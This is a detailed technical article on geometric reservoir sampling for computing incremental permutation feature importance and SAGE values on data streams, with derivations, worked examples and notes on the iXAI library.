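# Geometric sampling for removing features when measuring feature importance

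## What it means to remove a feature from a trained model

Geometric sampling is a technique for measuring how much a machine learning model relies on each of its inputs, called features, while new data keep arriving. A common way to measure that reliance is to withhold one feature and see how much worse the model predicts. The withheld value needs a replacement, which geometric sampling takes from a small store of past observations, where each new observation overwrites a randomly chosen old one. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique for models that learn from a continuous flow of data, and *iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) adopted it for a second, more elaborate measure of importance. The name refers to the geometric probability distribution.

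### Retraining and the restricted model

A model f takes a full list of d features, such as a loan applicant's age, salary and education, and returns a prediction. Most models cannot run if a value is missing from that list. One way to remove a feature is to train a second model without it and compare the two. This is practical for a single feature, but testing features one at a time misses overlaps between them. If two features carry the same information, removing either one makes little difference because the model can still use the other, so both appear worthless. A measure that accounts for such overlaps has to consider sets of features, and d features form 2^d sets. Training a model for every set would take 1,048,576 models for 20 features, and a number of models with 237 digits for the 784 pixels in a small image of a handwritten digit. *On Feature Removal for Explainability in Dynamic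 Environments* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2023) calls retraining on each subset "computationally prohibitive" for models that change with every observation.

Retraining also gives information about the data rather than about the existing model. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, distinguish between the predictive power that the best possible model could extract from a set of features and the power that one particular model draws from it. Finding out what an existing model depends on requires examining that model's own behaviour.

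Some recent models weaken the argument that retraining takes too much computation. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, receives the training data as part of its input and predicts in a single pass, so a user can leave columns out without training anything. *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* (Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues, 2024) uses this property to avoid approximate retraining, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to several ways of withholding features. However, the number of feature sets still grows exponentially with the number of features, and this method does not explain a model of another type that is already in use.

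The usual workaround is to use a restricted model, which is the trained model evaluated, without any further training, as if only the features in a set S were known. To make a prediction for an applicant whose salary is treated as unknown, one fills in other people's salaries, runs the model on each completed input and averages the outputs.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods simulate the removal of features. They showed that three independent choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it measures, and how it summarises the results as a score for each feature. Five of the methods illustrate the range of these choices.

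| Method | How it removes features | What it measures | How it summarises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Removes each feature alone |
| SHAP | Averages over replacement values | One prediction | Shapley value |
| Feature ablation | Trains separate models | Loss over the dataset | Removes each feature alone |
| Permutation importance | Averages over replacement values | Loss over the dataset | Removes each feature alone |
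| SAGE | Averages over replacement values | Loss over the dataset | Shapley value |

Geometric sampling is a way of carrying out the removal. It can serve any method that averages over replacement values.

Replacing a removed feature with a fixed value such as zero takes one model evaluation, while averaging over values that people in the data have takes many, but averaging avoids an arbitrary baseline. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. If "male" is coded as 0, replacing gender with zero gives it a score of 0 for a male subject. If "male" is coded as 1, and the model's coefficients change to match, the score is −10, even though the two models make identical predictions.

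### Marginal and conditional removal

That leaves open which people's values to use. Write S for the features the model may know, R for the removed ones, x for the observation at hand and X for a random observation. Marginal removal, which the literature also calls interventional, draws the removed features without regard to the kept ones:

f_marg(x, S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional removal, or observational removal, draws only values that fit the kept ones:

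f_cond(x, S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The two formulas give the same number when the kept and removed features are independent. If they are dependent, marginal removal can create inputs that could never occur.

The *agrawal* stream, an artificial dataset often used for tests, has such a pair. As Fumagalli and colleagues describe it, salaries are spread evenly between 20,000 and 150,000. Anyone who earns more than 75,000 gets no commission, and everyone else gets a commission between 10,000 and 75,000. Suppose we remove the commission of an applicant whose salary is 120,000. Marginal removal replaces it with the commission of another applicant chosen at random. About 42% of applicants earn 75,000 or less and so have a commission, which means the model's input could combine a salary of 120,000 with a commission of, say, 40,000, which is impossible in this dataset. Marginal removal can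 also pair a low salary with no commission, and over the whole population nearly half of all such replacements are impossible. Conditional removal would always insert a commission of zero for the applicant on 120,000.

The model never had to learn sensible answers for impossible inputs, so its outputs on them can distort the score. In their paper on SAGE, Covert and colleagues give a more formal argument for conditional removal. Among all functions that use only the kept features, the conditional average has the smallest mean squared difference from the full model. A restricted model that differs more may overstate how much removing a feature hurts performance.

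Marginal removal has the advantage of needing only past observations, whereas conditional removal needs an estimate of how the features depend on each other, for instance from a decision tree for each feature. Marginal removal also gives a score of exactly zero to any feature the model ignores, while conditional removal may credit such a feature because it helps predict one the model uses. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) treats the choice as dependent on the purpose, since marginal replacement can force the model to extrapolate and conditional replacement changes the question being answered. The basic form of geometric sampling uses marginal removal.

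### From losses to importance scores

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman proposed in 2001, is the simplest score that uses replacement values. One shuffles a single column of the dataset, leaves the other columns and the targets in place, and runs the model again. The rise in average loss is that feature's importance. Written with a loss function ℓ, a target Y and a value X′ᵢ that comes from another random observation, it is

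PI(i) = E[ ℓ( f(X with X′ᵢ in place of Xᵢ), Y ) ] − E[ ℓ( f(X), Y ) ]

This takes one altered copy of the data per feature. It also has the weakness of one-at-a-time removal, since it tests each feature only when all the others are present.

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, considers every set. The name for such a set is a coalition, from the branch of game theory that studies how groups of players share a joint gain. The coalition value v(S) is the amount by which the features in S reduce the model's expected loss, compared with knowing no feature:

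v(S) = E[ ℓ( f(X, ∅), Y ) ] − E[ ℓ( f(X, S), Y ) ]

Here f(X, ∅) is the model's average prediction, so the value of the empty coalition is 0, and the value of the coalition of all features is the model's full improvement over that average.

Dividing that improvement among the features is the task of the Shapley value. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. An employee's fair share is an average of the extra profit that this person brings to each possible group of colleagues. For feature i the formula is

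φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all coalitions S without i. The weights have a plain meaning. Put the features in a random order, reveal them to the model one by one, and note how much the loss falls when feature i appears. The Shapley value is the average of that fall over all orders. The scores add up to the value of the full coalition, two features that always contribute equally get equal scores, and a feature that never contributes gets zero. With two further conditions, one on sums of games and one on larger contributions, no other rule qualifies.

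SAGE values are the Shapley values of v. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional removal but estimate it with marginal removal, which is easier to sample. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses the name only for the conditional version. Both versions hold the trained model fixed.

### An example with exact numbers

In a simple example, two independent features, x1 and x2, each have mean 0 and variance 1. The target and the model's prediction both equal x1 + 2·x2, and the loss is the squared error. Because the features are independent, marginal and conditional removal give the same result.

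With no features, the restricted model predicts 0, the full model's average output. Its loss is the mean of (x1 + 2·x2)², which is 1 + 4 = 5. Given only x1, it averages over x2 and predicts x1. The error is then 2·x2, so the loss is 4. Given only x2, it predicts 2·x2, the error is x1 and the loss is 1. With both features, the loss is 0.

| Coalition | Restricted model | Expected loss | Coalition value |
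|---|---|---|---|
| No feature | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| x1 | x1 | 4 | 1 |
| x2 | 2·x2 | 1 | 4 |
| x1 and x2 | x1 + 2·x2 | 0 | 5 |

The two features can be added in two orders. If x1 comes first, it lowers the loss from 5 to 4, and x2 then lowers it from 4 to 0. If x2 comes first, it lowers the loss from 5 to 1, and x1 then lowers it from 1 to 0. In either order, x1 contributes 1 and x2 contributes 4, so these are their SAGE values. They sum to 5, the total reduction in loss.

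For the same model, permutation importance gives x1 a score of 2 and x2 a score of 8. After x1 is shuffled, the error is the difference between two independent values of x1, which has variance 1 + 1 = 2. The same reasoning gives 4 · 2 = 8 for x2. These scores are double the SAGE scores because SAGE averages the predictions over the replacement values before computing the loss, while permutation importance computes the loss of each prediction and then averages, so the randomness of the replacement adds to the error. Both methods rank the features the same way here, but their scores are on different scales.

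If the example's features are made fully dependent, with x2 an exact copy of x1, the target equals 3·x1 and the loss without any feature is 9. Under conditional removal, either feature reveals the other, so knowing one reduces the loss to 0 and each gets a SAGE value of 4.5. Under marginal removal, the replacement for a removed feature ignores the other. Knowing only x1 leaves a loss of 4, knowing only x2 leaves a loss of 1, and the SAGE values are 3 for x1 and 6 for x2. Both pairs of values sum to 9, but conditional removal splits the total equally because the features are interchangeable in the data, while marginal removal splits it according to the model's coefficients, 1 and 2.

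### Data streams and drift

All of this assumes a finished dataset and a finished model, but a data stream has neither. *River* (2020), the paper on a widely used software library for learning from data streams, describes a stream as an infinite sequence of items that the system does not store, and the model learns from one sample at a time. When an observation arrives at time t, the learning algorithm uses it to update the current model f_t to f_(t+1), then normally discards it. Typical applications include energy demand, credit risk and network intrusion.

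The source of the data can change as well. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines concept drift as a difference between the joint distributions of features and target at two points in time. The change may be sudden, may mix old and new data for a while, or may proceed in small steps. Its content matters more here than its speed:

- Function drift is a change in how the target depends on the features. A lender starts to decide by education where it used to decide by salary, while the same kinds of people apply.
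- Feature drift is a change in the distribution of the features themselves. Wages rise, and the lender's rule stays as it was.

Much of the literature calls these real and virtual drift. Oda (2026) says in *What Changed?* that real drift requires retraining, whereas retraining after virtual drift wastes labels and can make a model's probabilities less reliable. The two can also occur together. Fumagalli and colleagues produce "feature-drift" in their experiments by swapping the values of two or more features. This changes both the distribution of each column and which column predicts the target, so they count it as real drift.

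The type of drift determines whether old observations can be used as replacement values. After pure function drift, they remain usable because they still show what salaries look like. After feature drift, they are no longer usable because a salary from before the rise may produce an input that no longer occurs, even if salary is independent of every other feature.

### Coalitions and replacement observations

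Even on a fixed dataset, nobody computes SAGE values exactly once there are more than a few features. Chen and colleagues trace the difficulty of Shapley-based explanations to two separate sources, the removal of features and the sum over exponentially many coalitions. The sampling algorithm for SAGE handles both in one loop:

1. Pick an observation with its target, and put the features in a random order.
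2. Start from the average prediction and its loss.
3. Reveal the next feature. Estimate the restricted model's prediction by drawing replacement values m times for the features still hidden, running the model on each completed input and averaging the outputs.
4. Credit the fall in loss to the feature just revealed, and repeat step 3 until every feature is known.

The estimates are the averages of these credits over many rounds. The random order in step 1 selects coalitions with exactly the weights in the Shapley formula. Generating a random order of features requires no data, so the same method of selecting coalitions works on a stream.

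Step 3 requires data from which to draw replacement values. In their experiments, Covert and colleagues used a fixed background set: 512 observations for three of the datasets, 128 for the handwritten digits and all 334 training examples for a breast cancer dataset. They could do this because every observation was available from the start and each was as representative as any other. On a stream, storing every observation may be impossible, and older stored observations may describe conditions that no longer hold. Permutation importance has another problem on a stream. Shuffling the whole column pairs some observations with values from later ones, which, as Fumagalli and colleagues point out, do not exist yet at time t.

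The model changes as it learns from the stream, so earlier losses describe an earlier model. Muschalik and colleagues note that repeatedly running the batch SAGE estimator on a stream quickly becomes infeasible. An incremental method instead uses the current model to compute a few new terms for each arriving observation, then updates a running average with them.

Geometric sampling draws the replacement values for those new terms from a reservoir, a fixed-size store weighted towards recent data. Incremental permutation importance needs no other sampling, because it removes one feature at a time and has no coalitions to sample. Incremental SAGE also draws a random order of the features at each step, and it uses the reservoir for every coalition formed by following that order.

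## How the reservoir keeps, replaces and draws past observations

The reservoir has a fixed number of slots, L, and each slot holds the feature values of one past observation. Several removed features can therefore take their replacement values from the same observation. If a method removes both salary and commission in the *agrawal* loan data, the two replacement values occurred together in a past observation, although they may still be inconsistent with the features that were kept. The reservoir stores no predictions or losses. The current model runs on the stored values each time, so a change in the model alone does not make them out of date.

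The procedure that Fumagalli and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Store the first L observations, one per slot, without computing any importance scores.
2. When the next observation arrives, pick a slot uniformly at random and use its contents as the replacement observation.
3. Pick a slot again, independently of the first choice, and overwrite its contents with the new observation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every further observation.

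A method that averages over m inner draws repeats the step 2 pick m times before step 3. The table tracks a three-slot reservoir that observations 0, 1 and 2 have already filled.

| New observation | Slots before | Replacement observation | Slot to overwrite | Slots after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 | first | 3, 1, 2 |
| 4 | 3, 1, 2 | 3 | third | 3, 1, 4 |
| 5 | 3, 1, 4 | 1 | second | 3, 5, 4 |

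In this run, observation 1 is drawn twice, while observations 0 and 2 are replaced without ever being drawn. In the last row, the same slot is picked for both the draw and the replacement, so observation 1's values are used before it is overwritten.

The sampler has to draw a replacement before it overwrites a slot with the new observation. Otherwise, it could draw the new observation as its own replacement, which would leave the model's input unchanged and give an importance of zero for that step, however much the model relied on the feature. Fumagalli and colleagues note that such self-replacements lower permutation importance. With 100 slots, they would occur in one draw out of 100 and reduce the average score by 1%.

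### The probability of drawing each observation

The observations are numbered from 0, so the first L are observations 0 to L − 1. Let t0 = L be the time of the first draw, p = 1/L the chance that a given slot is picked, and P(s, r) the probability that the draw at time s picks observation r.

Take first an observation that arrived when the reservoir was already full, so r ≥ t0. It enters with certainty at the end of step r. Each of the steps r + 1 to s − 1 could then overwrite it, which makes s − r − 1 steps, and it survives each of them with probability 1 − p. If it is still there at time s, the draw picks it with probability p. Multiplying these gives

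P(s, r) = p(1 − p)^(s−r−1)  for r ≥ t0

For the first L observations the count is different, because no overwriting takes place while the reservoir is filling. All of them face their first risk at step t0 and have s − t0 steps to survive by time s, whatever their order of arrival:

P(s, r) = p(1 − p)^(s−t0)  for r < t0

In the three-slot example, p is 1/3. At time 5, observation 4 has a 1/3, or 9/27, probability of being drawn. Observation 3 has a probability of (1/3)(2/3), or 6/27, and observations 0, 1 and 2 each have a probability of (1/3)(2/3)², or 4/27. The five probabilities add up to 1.

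The same holds for any L and s. The first L observations together contribute L · p(1 − p)^(s−t0), which equals (1 − p)^(s−t0) because L · p = 1. The later ones form a geometric series:

p + p(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² + … + p(1 − p)^(s−t0−1) = 1 − (1 − p)^(s−t0)

The two parts sum to 1. The first part is also the probability that a draw still comes from the initial batch. With 100 slots, this probability is 37% at 100 steps after the first draw and 0.7% at 500.

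The appendix to the iPFI paper restates the two formulas but mistakenly puts observation t0 in the early group. In the three-slot example, this would give observation 3 a probability of 4/27, and the probabilities would sum to only 25/27. The proof that follows uses the correct grouping, so the mistake does not affect its result.

These probabilities apply to a single draw. Draws at neighbouring times are not independent, because they come from almost the same stored observations.

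### Age, half-life and memory

The age of a replacement observation is s − r, so the newest stored observation has age 1. Once the initial batch no longer matters, a draw has age a with probability p(1 − p)^(a−1). This is the geometric distribution, which also describes the number of die rolls needed to get a six. Its mean is 1/p, so replacement observations are L steps old on average.

The half-life is the number of steps after which an observation's chance of selection has fallen by half. Solving (1 − p)^h = 1/2 gives

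h = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69 · L

For 100 slots this is 69 steps. The mean age is higher than the half-life because a few very old observations raise it.

| Slots (L) | Mean age of a draw | Half-life | Age that 5% of draws exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 34 | 148 |
| 100 | 100 | 69 | 298 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,994 |

When the reservoir first fills, its observations have ages from 1 to L. Their mean age is (L + 1)/2, or 50.5 for 100 slots, which is below the long-run mean of L. At each later step, every stored observation becomes one step older unless the new one overwrites it. The mean age k steps after the first draw is therefore L − (1 − p)^k · (L − 1)/2. For 100 slots, the mean age is 82 after 100 steps and 99.7 after 500.

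With one draw per step, an observation that enters the full reservoir stays for L draws on average. Each draw picks it with probability p = 1/L, so it serves as the replacement once on average. But the probability that it leaves without ever serving is (1 − p)/(2 − p), which is just under one half for 100 slots.

The reservoir holds L observations however long the stream runs. The electricity-price stream *elec2*, one of the test streams in the iPFI paper, has 45,312 observations with eight features each. A reservoir of 100 observations stores 800 values, compared with 362,496 for the whole stream. L also determines how recent the replacement values are, so memory size and recency cannot be chosen separately in this basic form. A larger reservoir lowers the collision probability, the chance that two draws pick the same past observation. This reduces the noise but makes the replacement values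 older.

The reservoir's memory stays fixed only if new observations overwrite old ones once it is full, and the pseudo-code in the iSAGE preprint has an error in this step. Muschalik and colleagues give the condition for adding an observation without removing another as |R| ≤ n, where R is the reservoir and n is the number of observations seen so far. This condition is always true because the reservoir can never contain more observations than have arrived. A program that followed the pseudo-code literally would therefore never overwrite anything, and would store the entire stream and draw from all of it with equal probability. The condition should be |R| < L, because the accompanying text describes a reservoir of length L that is full at time L.

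### Vitter's reservoir and the sliding window

Fumagalli and colleagues offer uniform sampling, which draws from all past observations with equal probability, as the alternative to geometric sampling for streams whose features do not drift. It does not require storing the stream. For a feature with a few known categories, a running count of each category is enough. For other features, one can use the reservoir sampling method that Jeffrey Vitter published in 1985.

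Vitter's method also begins by storing the first L observations. After that, the nth observation enters with probability L/n, and if it enters, it overwrites a random slot. This keeps all observations so far equally likely to be in the reservoir. Suppose each earlier observation is in the reservoir with probability L/(n − 1) just before the nth arrives. The nth overwrites any particular slot with probability (L/n) · (1/L) = 1/n, so each stored observation stays with probability (n − 1)/n. Each earlier observation is therefore in the reservoir afterward with probability L/(n − 1) · (n − 1)/n = L/n, the same as the nth.

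The contents of such a reservoir change more and more slowly. If it has 100 slots, the 10,000th observation has a 1% chance of entering and the millionth has a 0.01% chance. An observation now in the reservoir has a 50% chance of still being there when the stream has doubled in length. In geometric sampling, every observation enters the reservoir, and the half-life of observations there stays constant.

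Aggarwal (2006), in *On Biased Reservoir Sampling in the Presence of Stream Evolution*, illustrates the drawback of giving every past observation an equal chance of being in the sample. If a stream has run for a year and a user asks about the past hour, only about 0.01% of a uniform sample is relevant, and that share falls as the stream continues.

A sliding window, at the opposite extreme, keeps the latest L observations and drops each one at a fixed age. The table compares the three kinds of store, each with 100 slots, after 10,000 observations.

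| Store | Chance that the latest observation entered | Mean age of a draw | Draws older than 100 steps | Draws older than 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 100% | 50.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Geometric reservoir | 100% | 100 | 37% | 0.004% |
| Vitter's reservoir | 1% | 5,000.5 | 99% | 90% |

For the same memory, the window supplies the most recent values. A window would need 199 slots to have the same mean age as a geometric reservoir of 100. The window is also just as easy to program, so it would be the better choice if only recency mattered.

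The argument for a reservoir is that it keeps older observations that the window lacks. Aggarwal calls a pure sliding window "rather unstable" because it loses the entire earlier history. That argument concerns databases, whose users sometimes ask about the distant past. It applies only partly to feature removal, where the replacement values should describe the current population. Hentschel, Haas and Tian (2019), in *Temporally-Biased Sampling Schemes for Online Model Management*, give a reason closer to this use. They periodically retrain models on a sample that favours recent data but includes some old data for robustness.

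Daily patterns show how this could matter for replacement values. If a household's electricity meter sends a reading every ten minutes, a window of the last 100 readings at 11 p.m. reaches back only to about 6:20 that morning, so it has no replacement values from the previous night. In a geometric reservoir of the same size, almost a quarter of the draws are more than a day old. These older values become a disadvantage when the features have changed permanently.

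The published experiments do not show which store is better for supplying replacement values. Fumagalli and colleagues compared geometric sampling with uniform sampling. Muschalik and colleagues tested a sliding window, but used it to recompute all the SAGE scores from scratch, not to supply replacement values.

### Aggarwal's biased reservoir

The overwriting rule predates its use for feature removal. Aggarwal wanted a sample in which the chance that it contains observation r at time t is proportional to e^(−λ(t−r)), where λ sets how fast old observations lose weight. The algorithm starts with an empty reservoir of n = 1/λ slots and adds every new observation. If a fraction F of the slots is full, the new observation overwrites a random stored one with probability F and otherwise takes an empty slot.

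When the reservoir is full, F equals 1 and every new observation overwrites a random stored one, which is the same update as in geometric sampling. Aggarwal shows that this rule produces exponential weights with λ equal to one divided by the reservoir size, which closely matches the probabilities above. With 100 slots, for example, an observation has a 99% chance of staying in the reservoir at each step, and the exponential weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.01), or about 0.99005. Aggarwal used the reservoir for database queries and classification. Fumagalli and colleagues, who cite Vitter's paper but not Aggarwal's, used one to remove features and analyzed the resulting importance estimates.

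The two methods differ in how they fill the reservoir. Aggarwal's rule amounts to picking one of the n slots at random, full or empty, and writing the new observation there. Every observation therefore has the same chance of being overwritten at each step after it arrives, so the exponential weights hold from the start. In geometric sampling, the first L observations have equal weights until they are replaced.

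Aggarwal's version takes longer to fill because new observations increasingly land on occupied slots. With 100 slots, it needs an expected 69 arrivals to fill half the reservoir and 519 to fill all of it, including 100 for the last slot alone. Geometric sampling needs exactly 100 arrivals to fill the reservoir. The faster filling seems worth the temporary distortion of the weights when importance estimates should start early and draw on varied replacements.

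Exponential weights are easier to maintain than other weightings that favour recent data, because every stored observation's chance of being in the reservoir falls by the same fraction at each step. The program only has to overwrite a random observation when a new one arrives, and it does not need to record arrival times. With an arbitrary weighting, the relative chances of the stored observations may shift at every step, so the program may have to revise the whole reservoir at each arrival. In 2006 Aggarwal described it as an open problem whether arbitrary weightings could be maintained in a single pass over the data.

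Aggarwal also found a way to make the age of stored observations depend less on the reservoir's size. Suppose someone wants a mean age of about 10,000 steps but has room for only 1,000 observations. If each new observation enters with probability 0.1, a stored observation has a 0.1/1,000, or one in 10,000, chance of being replaced at each step. The weights then decline as slowly as in a reservoir ten times the size. Filling the reservoir takes about ten times as long as it would if every observation entered, so Aggarwal's refined version starts by admitting every observation and gradually lowers the entry probability.

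Aggarwal proves that a sample without duplicates and with these exponential weights cannot be larger than about 1/λ. A geometric reservoir of 1,000 observations therefore cannot have a mean age of 100 steps, because new observations do not arrive fast enough.

### The iXAI library

The researchers who developed iPFI and iSAGE provide both methods in iXAI, an open-source Python library. According to ixai's *Source code for explainer.base*, the library creates a geometric reservoir with 100 slots by default if the user declares the setting to be dynamic, meaning that the model changes over time. In a static setting, it creates a uniform reservoir of the same size. Neither reservoir stores target values by default, because only the features need replacements. The documentation of ixai gives the same defaults for iSAGE, with one inner draw. The program takes the values of all removed features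 jointly unless the user chooses otherwise.

Users who create a store directly have more options, which ixai's *storage* page lists. They must set the geometric store's size, while the uniform store's size defaults to 1,000. Other classes keep every observation, only the last one, or a sliding window of the last k. Users can replace the geometric reservoir with a window of the same size and compare the results on their own stream. Another class keeps small reservoirs in the leaves of decision trees, for conditional removal.

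The geometric store also has an optional "constant_probability" setting. The name suggests a fixed entry probability like Aggarwal's, which would let a small reservoir cover a longer period.

The uniform store uses a faster variant of Vitter's method, which calculates in advance how many arrivals to skip before the next one enters, rather than making a random decision about each. In ixai's *Source code for storage.uniform_reservoir_storage*, the store adds every arrival while the number of observations seen is at most the reservoir's size. The faulty condition in the iSAGE pseudo-code becomes this test if |R| is read as the reservoir's capacity and the two sides are swapped, so the error is probably a reversal.

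## Permutation importance updated one observation at a time

Fumagalli and colleagues devised geometric sampling for incremental permutation feature importance (iPFI). iPFI replaces one value in one new observation at a time, rather than shuffling a whole column. It measures the resulting increase in loss and averages these increases over time.

### One step of the method

When observation x_t arrives with its target y_t, the method draws a replacement observation x′ from the reservoir and computes a difference for feature i:

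λ_t(i) = ℓ( f_t(x_t with x′ᵢ as feature i), y_t ) − ℓ( f_t(x_t), y_t )

It then moves the running estimate a small step towards that difference:

PI_t(i) = (1 − α) · PI_(t−1)(i) + α · λ_t(i)

The smoothing parameter α lies between 0 and 1. The loss on the unaltered observation is the same for every feature, so the model runs once for that loss and once more per feature. With d features, this takes d + 1 model evaluations per observation, or m·d + 1 with m inner draws. The eight features of *elec2* therefore require nine evaluations with one inner draw.

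In the introductory example for ixai, the program predicts, then explains, and only then trains the model on the new observation, so both losses come from data the model has not yet learned from. According to ixai's *Source code for explainer.pfi*, the library draws new replacement values for each feature and updates the reservoir once, after the last feature. The published procedure starts only once the reservoir is full, whereas the library computes its first differences on the second observation, when the first observation is the only possible replacement.

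For example, one rule in the *agrawal* generator approves loan applicants under 40 if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000, those from 40 to 59 if they earn between 75,000 and 125,000, and those 60 or over if they earn between 25,000 and 75,000. Suppose a model has learned this rule perfectly, and the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A 35-year-old applicant who earns 90,000 arrives, and the model correctly approves the loan, so the original loss is 0. With α = 0.01, the update is as follows.

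| Feature | Own value | Replacement | New decision | Difference | Old estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 90,000 | 120,000 | Refuse | 1 | 0.4700 | 0.99 · 0.4700 + 0.01 · 1 = 0.4753 |
| Age | 35 | 50 | Approve | 0 | 0.3450 | 0.99 · 0.3450 + 0.01 · 0 = 0.3416 |

A difference can also be negative. If the model had misclassified this applicant and the replacement salary corrected the mistake, the difference would be −1.

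The estimates should settle near the exact values that Fumagalli and colleagues derive for this rule. In every age group, the approved band covers 5/13 of the salary range. A random new salary changes the decision when exactly one of the original and new salaries lies inside the band, which has probability 2 · (5/13) · (8/13) = 0.473. Of all salaries, 10/13 are approved in some age groups and refused in others. A random new age changes the decision for 4/9 of applicants with those salaries, so the value for age is (10/13) · (4/9) = 0.342.

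### Why one replacement is enough

The difference from a single random replacement is very noisy, but its expected value is correct because permutation importance is defined as an average of losses over all possible replacements. More inner draws reduce the noise without changing the expected value. The code in ixai follows this definition by computing a loss for each draw and then averaging the losses.

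The same shortcut would bias SAGE, which averages the predictions before computing the loss. In the earlier example with the target x1 + 2·x2, the exact loss without x1 is 1. With m inner draws, the expected loss is 1 + 1/m, so it is 2 with a single draw.

The proof that each difference is unbiased assumes that observations are independent and come from one distribution, but in many streams they are not independent. When neighbouring observations resemble each other, a recent replacement is often close to the value it replaces, so the rise in loss is too small. Suppose that in the same example the correlation between x1 and its own value a steps earlier is 0.9^a. With 100 slots, geometric sampling would then give x1 an expected score of about 1.83 instead of 2, a shortfall of 8%. Uniform sampling over a long stream would avoid nearly all of this shortfall, because most of the replacements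 it draws are old.

### Smoothing and the equivalent window

Repeated updates produce a weighted sum of all past differences, where the difference from step s has weight α(1 − α)^(t−s). Like the reservoir's drawing probabilities, these weights decline geometrically with age. The reservoir size L determines how old the replacement values are when the method computes a difference, and α determines how long that difference affects the estimate. With the library's defaults of α = 0.001 and 100 slots, a difference is on average 999 steps old, and its replacement value was on average already 100 steps old when the method used it.

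To choose α, it helps to think of a plain average over the last N differences. Their ages run from 0 to N − 1, with a mean of (N − 1)/2. The mean age under exponential smoothing is (1 − α)/α, and setting the two equal gives

α = 2/(N + 1)

This conversion equates α = 0.001 with a window of 1,999 observations and α = 0.01 with one of 199. It matches only the mean age. About 14% of the weight still falls on differences older than N steps, which a real window would drop.

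Fumagalli and colleagues found α values from 0.001 to 0.01 reasonable on *elec2*, calling the low end conservative and the high end reactive. They judged this from single runs and one feature, the electricity price in New South Wales, so the range is only a starting point for other streams. ixai's *Source code for utils.tracker.exponential_smoothing* contains the update formula unchanged. It accepts any α from 0, which would freeze the estimate, to 1, which would keep only the latest difference. If the user declares the model fixed, the library weights all observations equally instead.

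### The bias from starting at zero

In the journal version of the iPFI paper, the estimate starts at zero. If the model and the data distribution stay fixed, every difference has the true importance PI(i) as its expected value, but the weights do not yet add up to 1. From the first draw at time t0 up to time t, they add up to 1 − (1 − α)^(t−t0+1). The expected estimate is therefore too low by

PI(i) − E[PI_t(i)] = (1 − α)^(t−t0+1) · PI(i)

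The reservoir does not appear in this formula, so geometric and uniform sampling have the same bias. With α = 0.001, scores are on average 37% too low after 1,000 updates and 5% too low after 3,000. The average shortfall drops below 1% after 4,603 updates, or after 459 with α = 0.01. It is the same proportion for every feature, so the expected ranking does not change. However, someone watching the scores rise early on could mistake this for the model learning to use its features.

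The preprint instead sets the first estimate equal to the first difference, so the weights always add up to 1 and the bias disappears. It nevertheless gives the same bias formula, which is correct only when the estimate starts at zero. Under the preprint's rule, the first difference also dominates the estimate for a long time, even though it is a single noisy value.

*iPDP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method that plots a feature's effect and avoids both problems by starting at zero and dividing the result by the sum of the weights so far. The table shows the results of all three rules for a feature with a true importance of 2, after 1,000 updates with α = 0.001.

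| Starting rule | Expected estimate | Weight of the first difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.26 | 0.04% |
| First difference | 2 | 37% |
| Zero, then divide by the sum of the weights | 2 | 0.06% |

The third rule costs one division per estimate and seems the best choice for iPFI as well.

### When the model keeps changing

When the model keeps learning, most of the differences in the average come from earlier versions of it. Fumagalli and colleagues limit the resulting error with this bound:

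| E[PI_t(i)] − PI(i, f_t) | ≤ δ + δ_R + O((1 − α)^t)

The left side is the gap between the expected estimate and the importance of feature i for the current model. On the right, δ is an upper limit on how far, on average, the outputs of any earlier model since t0 differ from the current model's on real observations. δ_R is the same limit for inputs in which feature i has a replacement value. The last term is the bias from starting at zero.

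If a prediction moves by 0.02, its absolute error changes by at most 0.02. So if earlier models' predictions differ from the current model's by at most 0.02 on real inputs and 0.03 on altered ones, the expected score is within 0.05 of the current model's true score once the start no longer affects it. The bias vanishes in the long run only if the model converges.

The bound is often loose because δ and δ_R must cover every model since the first draw, including the barely trained early ones. An intermediate step in the proof is more informative because it multiplies the gap for each earlier model by the weight of its difference. If a model changed abruptly 5,000 steps ago and has been stable since, then with α = 0.001, differences from before the change carry at most 0.7% of the weight, but δ and δ_R reflect the whole change.

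The theorem also covers fewer cases than the software. It requires a loss that measures distance, such as absolute error, and the argument fails for squared error, although the library accepts both. It assumes that the data distribution stays the same, so it applies to a model that is still learning but not to a stream with feature drift.

### Running time

The journal version includes a running-time study that the preprint lacks. Fumagalli and colleagues trained an adaptive random forest, an ensemble of decision trees for data streams, on seven datasets with and without iPFI, ten times each. The table gives the extra time as a multiple of the time without explanations, and the share of it spent on model predictions.

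| Dataset | Features | Extra time | Share spent on predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stagger* | 3 | 0.73 | 95.9% |
| *elec2* | 8 | 1.21 | 98.9% |
| *agrawal* | 9 | 1.41 | 98.7% |
| *adult* | 14 | 1.98 | 99.1% |
| *bank* | 16 | 2.39 | 99.1% |
| *insects* | 33 | 5.07 | 99.0% |
| *ozone* | 72 | 7.72 | 99.8% |

On *elec2*, training with explanations took 2.2 times as long as training alone. Drawing from the reservoir, updating it and smoothing the scores together took about 1% of the extra time, so a faster reservoir would save almost nothing. Running the altered inputs in parallel could save a lot of time.

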